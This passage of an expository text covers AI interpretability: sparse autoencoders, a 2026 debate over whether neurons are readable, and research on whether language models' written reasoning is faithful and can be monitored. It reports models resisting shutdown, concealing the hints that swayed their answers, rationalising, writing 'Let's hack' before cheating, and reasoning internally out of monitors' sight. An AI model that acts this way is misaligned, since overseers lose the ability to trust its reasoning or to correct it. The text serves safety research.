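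A picture of a car and a cat causes a different problem. Rebuilding it from "car" and "cat" at full strength adds a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for "car with cat", pointing along (1, 0), adds only λ. An autoencoder with a spare feature can lower the penalty by using it for "car with cat". It would then contain a concept that the network never stored separately, and people looking through its features could not easily tell.

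In 2023 a team at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Most of these were invisible in single neurons. The company thought the main obstacle to reading large models was now engineering rather than science. The next year it extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affected its behavior.

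Researchers also applied the method to InceptionV1 and reported that it split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability startup, let the public adjust such features in an open model.

In 2024, OpenAI used an autoencoder with 16 million features to reconstruct GPT-4's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the real activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computing, which showed how much the method left out.

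### Doubts and a deadline

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. The team trained one detector on a model's raw activity. It was only a weighted sum, like the one Samuel had used for checkers, but it worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on. Detectors that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse on these new kinds of requests. If the autoencoder had found the concepts the model used, the detectors using its features should have done better there. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

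By December the team had changed direction. Neel Nanda, who led it, and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that over the previous year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring whether their methods helped.

That same month, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warned that researchers could get plausible explanations even from networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because when thousands of spots are tested, a few will match by chance. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that saliency maps could look plausible even for random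 networks, and sparse autoencoders now had the same weakness.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott had made a more general case against the program in May. They argued that a model that takes up terabytes can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, any more than the weather can. Among other examples, they cited a DeepMind project that spent months studying how a model with 70 billion weights answered multiple-choice questions. The resulting explanation held only partly when the researchers changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to work from the top down, by studying patterns across the whole network and using them to control what it does.

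Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", he worried that AI would become extremely powerful before anyone understood it. He set his company the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wanted a tool like a brain scan that could check a model for signs of lying or seeking power.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is persuasive against the goal of completely explaining a large model. It is weaker against Amodei's goal, since a doctor can find a tumor on a scan without being able to explain the brain. But scans are useful because doctors have seen many confirmed tumors, and nobody has a comparable collection of AI systems known to have developed harmful aims on their own. Researchers mostly practice on models in which they have planted a fault.

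### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata joined Goodfire after leaving OpenAI. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and that researchers should study a network's own neurons without first translating them into something else.

He begins with the circuit he and Olah found in 2019, which appeared to store a car signal among dog neurons. It was the only example they published and the only one he ever saw. If the network had been storing the car there, some later neuron would have to read the combination and recover the car, as the later layer does in the example with neurons A and B, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, gives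 his new account of the dog neurons, which is that they detect whether an object is facing the camera head-on, with two matching sides. Dogs in photographs often face the camera this way, as do some cars, and the signal goes on to circuits for both.

He similarly reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to V shapes, including pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of some cars and the spray from a fireboat. Rounded things, such as balls and wheels, push its activity in the opposite direction.

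According to Leiphone, Cammarata blames the mistake on feature visualization. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so a computer could often raise a neuron's activity by adding whiskers or fur to an image. The researchers saw the fur and concluded they had found an animal neuron. Cammarata's newer method generates images that activate the network much as real photographs do, and he also looks at what suppresses the neuron.

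The V shape is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers cases nobody had mentioned and predicts what should have the opposite effect. But people are good at finding a common element after the fact, and a V is easy to find in a photograph. In a stricter test, someone would choose new pictures using only the description and check whether the neuron responds.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, he found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem.

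He then trained versions of the network with different numbers of neurons, over a 300-fold range of sizes, and found all of them broadly readable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. In the most extreme case, Leiphone reports, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each of the ten covered a broader category, rather than the jumble of unrelated things that superposition predicts. One, for example, responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

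This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because Cammarata created the shortage that was supposed to cause superposition and found no superposition. But it comes from one layer that handles simple shapes, and cars, cats and legal terms may be harder to merge into a sensible category than curves at different angles.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining puzzling neurons result from what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron detects grows outward like the branches of a tree. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was polysemantic. With enough steps, a person could connect any two things this way, so the explanation is convincing only where researchers have watched the neuron change during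 training. Cammarata has done this for some neurons and says the pattern held in all of them.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a function that reduces negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies the two results. Its activity can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions often have different functions. Cammarata calls these directions poles and counts them separately.

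In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Because the model has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, that small share is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

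Earlier results had been dismal. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. In the small model that Anthropic studied that year, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent comes partly from counting different things. The OpenAI project had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron, then scored how well the description predicted the neuron's activity on text. The 90 percent is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main job. A pole could have one main job even if its description predicted its activity poorly. The two projects also studied different models with different tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and how much weak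 activity matters. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Some of the improvement came from better tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have other, unrelated functions until researchers noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the words before the point where the neuron was active.

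Others had returned to neurons before Cammarata. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a model's neurons were as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire retired its autoencoder interface in February.

The essay still caused a sensation. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". One person joked that even Yudkowsky would have to become less pessimistic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

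### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with more systematic tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model sends each word or piece of a word to a few of its many sub-networks. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each neuron.

| Question | Test | Result |
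|---|---|---|
| Do only a few neurons matter at a time? | Turn off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the chosen sub-networks | The model's prediction error rose by 2.9% |
| Does the description say when a neuron is active? | A second AI reads it and picks out passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Does it say how active the neuron is, word by word? | Turn the neuron off, then put back values guessed from the description | Recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
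| Does it work beyond known examples? | Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion words and word pieces |

The last test is the most convincing, because the description led the researchers to an input outside the collection they had searched. The V-shape explanation of the car neuron still needs this kind of test.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison is with random text. Most passages have nothing to do with cars, so describing a car neuron as "vehicles" or even "transport" would work nearly as well as the correct description. In ordinary use, the second AI could also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the AI is right 95 percent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. It would flag about 51 passages in every 1,000, and only one of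 them would activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also ran baselines with random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This comparison matters because of what Szegedy's team found in 2013. If random mixtures also seem to have one main function, the method itself is producing the simplicity. The headline figures in the table compare the descriptions with random text, or with the most damage that anyone could have repaired, but not with random directions.

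The first result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in prediction error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Someone trying to follow how a large model chose one word would have more neurons to examine, even if each one were clear.

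Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached conclusions close to Goodfire's by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in an open model was active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the model more likely to produce "John", since the program is John the Ripper. The neuron looked polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activated it did not mention John.

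Superposition may still exist elsewhere in these models. Every layer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen3-32B the list has 5,120 entries, and all 1.6 million neurons write to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition happens in this list and not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons without having shown that the whole network is easy to read.

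Some concepts may not fit single neurons or straight directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a network trained on a simulated car that has to drive out of a valley. The network represented the car's position along a curve, so when the researchers moved its internal activity in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the output became garbled partway, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place.

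### What a label leaves out

Saying that a neuron responds to cars only labels it. Explaining the neuron also requires knowing which neurons feed it, with what weights, and what the network does with its output. In 2020, researchers explained one such step, in which neurons that detect windows and wheels feed a neuron that detects cars. Predicting the network's behavior takes much more, because the final output depends on many such steps at once.

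The pneumonia network shows that correct labels can be of little use. All 46 of its inputs were correctly labeled from the start, including one for asthma, but the danger came from how the network used them. XCON's maintainers had a similar problem, even though they could read its rules one at a time.

This difference explains most of the disagreement about Cammarata's essay. *MIT Technology Review* collected responses from other researchers, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about how far the field has come. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because a person could label nearly every neuron and still understand almost none of the computation. The 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B form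 more than a trillion pairs.

Christopher Potts, who had defended interpretability against skeptics the year before, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The November paper partly answers the first complaint because it tested the descriptions, but it tested them one neuron at a time, so it doesn't answer the second. Guessing one neuron's activity well enough to repair 73 percent of the damage leaves an error that the rest of the network can absorb. Nobody would expect the model to keep working if people replaced every neuron with a guess of that quality.

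Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. His own team had already stopped waiting for complete explanations. Cammarata partly agrees. He told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compares the results with the field's original purpose. It quotes a 2021 paper in which Anthropic researchers hoped to discover new safety problems through reverse-engineering, and perhaps even to anticipate those of future models. A description based on a neuron's activity in ordinary text is least reliable in the unusual situations where such problems are likely to appear. The critique also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work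 on models with secret designs.

### Amodei's target in late 2026

Amodei's phrase "by 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end. Researchers had not reached the goal by early December 2026.

The best recent evidence on detection is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), in which the same two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same about sparse autoencoders the year before.

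Neurons were more useful where nobody had labeled examples. They helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model through extra training. Examining neurons also showed that most of the methods the two researchers tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could easily have missed. But in the auditing experiments, the researchers had planted the hidden behavior themselves and had a copy of the model from before the change to compare it with. Someone checking a new model for faults from its original training has neither advantage.

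An audit that found nothing wrong would also be hard to interpret. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as being optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little". An auditor who finds a neuron that is active whenever a model lies has learned something definite, but one who finds no such neuron may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong description.

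In 2025, Potts considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. For now, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and he would fund interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests stop working.

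## Written reasoning in language models and whether it can be believed

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before it answers, it can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Anyone who reads English can follow this text, so people would have much less need to study neurons if it were faithful, meaning that it accurately reflected how the model reached its answer. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether it is faithful.

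### From worked examples to reasoning models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models a few solved problems with the working shown, followed by a new problem. The models wrote out their own working in the same format and got more answers right. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to a question had a similar effect.

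Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. If the model has to answer at once, it must find the third side and add all three before it writes anything. If it first writes that the third side is 13, it can read that number back and only has to add 5, 12 and 13.

This text was a doubtful guide to the model's reasons, because developers had trained the models to produce writing that people liked, and the working was under the same pressure to look good as everything else. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, changed this. During training, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought and then an answer, and a program checks only the answer. If it is correct, the training procedure makes the tokens that led to it more likely. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that the first results that made OpenAI confident in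 this approach came in mid-2023. (Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist.)

The chain of thought is a little like the hidden units in a network, because nobody specifies what it should contain and training shapes it only through its effect on the answer. But it is mostly readable, because the model has already learned to write from human text.

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda was astonished that models "just think in English," and he described a case where reading their reasoning had been useful. Another research group had reported that models resisted being shut down while working on math problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues read the chains of thought and found the models reasoning that they couldn't finish the problems if they were shut down. When he changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown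 was more important, the models stopped resisting. The explanation is convincing because he tested it by changing the instructions, instead of relying only on what the models wrote.

### Biased examples and planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of faithfulness in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples, with the options in the examples reordered so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position in the new question too, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and that the models argued in detail for the wrong answers in their chains of thought without ever mentioning the pattern.

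Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has deliberately introduced a bias. Nanda mentioned models that answer yes, with an argument, both when asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminum and when asked whether aluminum has a higher one than magnesium. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a general tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument does.

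In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. One hint was a suggestion from the user, for example, and another was an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. An invented question shows how such a test works:

Which planet has the longest day: (A) Mercury, (B) Venus, (C) Mars or (D) Jupiter?

Without a hint, the model writes that Venus takes 243 Earth days to turn once, longer than any other planet, and answers B. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. This time the model writes that a day should be measured from one sunrise to the next, which takes about 176 Earth days on Mercury and 117 on Venus, and answers A.

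Every statement in the second answer is true, but the professor's opinion probably caused the change of definition, and the text doesn't mention the professor. The researchers would count this as a failure to acknowledge the hint. If hints moved 40 answers to the suggested option and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 10 of them, the model would score 25 percent.

That was roughly the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness. When Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded following the hints, the models learned to follow them but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

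These scores may understate how faithful the text is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the planet example, the model may really have compared the times between sunrises, in which case the text is true but incomplete. An incomplete account is still a problem for anyone trying to predict whether the model will give the same answer to a user who doesn't mention a professor.

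In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the final result was 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backward to get the 0.8, although the written calculation presented the 0.8 as a step toward the answer.

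### Whether newer models acknowledge more

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, comparing each model's answers to 498 questions with and without the same six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint. As a second measure, Young searched the text for words that signal an acknowledgment and had three other AI models vote on the unclear cases.

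| Model | Acknowledged the hint, single judge | Acknowledged the hint, word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (newer) | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (newer, same developer) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The figures are much higher than in 2025, but the figure for DeepSeek-R1, which Anthropic had already tested, also rose, from 39 to 74.8 percent. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A third team had put the same model at 59 percent. Because results for a single model vary this much, the headline numbers alone are not enough to conclude that models became more open between 2025 and 2026.

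Comparisons within Young's study are safer, because every model received the same hints and was scored by the same judges. In both pairs in the table, the newer model scored higher on both measures. This is some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only two pairs, and the models in each pair differ in more than age. Size made little difference among the 12 models. Training seems to matter more, since the team that scored DeepSeek-R1 at 59 percent scored DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning, at only 7 percent.

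Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that rewarding correct answers made chains of thought more informative only with some kinds of training data, and that better performance did not imply greater transparency.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints about unauthorized access to the answers 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged reminders of their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A high acknowledgment rate for one kind of hint is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's written reasoning about another.

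Most users never see the full chain of thought, only the final answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint was acknowledged in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In 11.8 percent, it was acknowledged in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88 percent for someone who also read the chains of thought.

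### When the text has to carry the computation

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that called chains of thought a "new and fragile" opportunity for safety. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. The researchers wanted developers to have automated monitors read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehavior, to measure how informative they were, and to consider those measurements before training or releasing a model. They accepted that the text is incomplete but argued that a monitor can be useful without seeing everything. For example, models had sometimes written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on tasks.

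Researchers also had a reason to think that some of the text must be part of the model's actual reasoning. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information upward through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. While computing a token, the model can't send information back down to an earlier layer. It can only run a result through the earlier layers again by writing it as a token and reading it back.

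Take a simple rule that has to be applied one step at a time: if a number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Starting from 7, the first twelve results are

22, 11, 34, **17**, 52, 26, 13, **40**, 20, 10, 5, **16**.

Suppose a transformer has to start with 7 and apply a rule twelve times, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. If the transformer has four layers, each of which can apply the rule once, it can get from 7 to 17 before writing anything. To get to the twelfth result, it has to write down 17, work from there to 40, write that down, and work from there to 16. If someone changed the written 17 to 18 and let the model continue, its final answer would be 17 instead of 16. The written numbers are part of the computation, so the model can't have made them up after reaching its answer.

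Real models have many more layers and can do many things at once, but the same limit applies to any task that takes enough steps in sequence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that on tasks that are hard enough, the chain of thought becomes "a necessary part of the computation".

This argument is compatible with the hint experiments. Copying a suggested answer takes so few steps that a model can do it without writing anything about it. Planning a complicated deception would take many steps, and some of them would probably appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious risks require this longer kind of reasoning, but they call it an open question.

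Another gap in the argument is that a model may need to write something, but not in a form people can understand. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra tokens let them do more computation. OpenAI's o3 already wrote in shorthand such as "poly not work, try different". People could still guess what that meant, but training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's writing readable.

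Barez and colleagues are more skeptical. They think chains of thought often rationalize an answer the model reached in some other way. In one of their examples, a model wrote that a triangle's longest side was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. A reader who followed the text would have gotten a different answer from the model's. They also had an AI system classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and found that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, relied on the text being a true account of how the model worked.

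The skeptics and the signatories disagree less than this suggests. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can be useful for monitoring and may help models solve hard problems. They object to treating it as an explanation without checking it. They also reject the excuse that people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too, partly because people in important jobs have to support their accounts with records that others can examine.

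A rule trace has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a language model's written reasoning. MYCIN's trace accurately showed which rules the program had used, but it left out the reason for the tetracycline rule. A language model can supply that reason and discuss when a doctor should break the rule, but something else, such as a remark in the patient's notes, may have led it to recommend a different drug. In this respect, a chain of thought is closer to a person thinking aloud than to Logic Theorist's printout.

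Korbak and colleagues also warned that training a model to make its reasoning look a certain way can make the text less informative. Training may also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing chains of thought that carried more information about their answers, and reported that monitors then predicted unsafe responses better.

### Reasoning without words

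The argument that hard tasks require written steps depends on the design of today's transformers, which engineers can change. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal activity that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. Some experimental models skip the token and feed those numbers back in as the next input, a method called latent reasoning that leaves no text to read.

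A looped transformer does something similar by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. With three loops, the four-layer model in the example could apply the rule twelve times and write 16 without writing 17 or 40.

In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. OpenAI's Pachocki, who had signed the 2025 statement, warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) accused OpenAI of being about to cross a safety red line.

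The UK AI Security Institute has since measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra could solve math problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty for people, and they don't translate directly into how long a plan a model could form without writing it down. But models no longer have to leave a written record of any task below the new limit.

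Changes in design are only part of the cause. Pachocki and his colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models also reason better without words when they have lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of the first stage of training, so developers can't avoid this effect just by refusing to build looped models. The blogger draganover collected evidence of the same connection in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) and asked all the leading companies to publish their figures.

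OpenAI had been more reassuring in March, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, Pachocki and his colleagues expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grew more intelligent. In December, the UK institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

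Models still write out their reasoning on long tasks, and monitors still read it. If more of that reasoning moves into loops inside the model, researchers will be able to record the numbers on every pass, but they will have to work out what those numbers mean, as they do with neurons.
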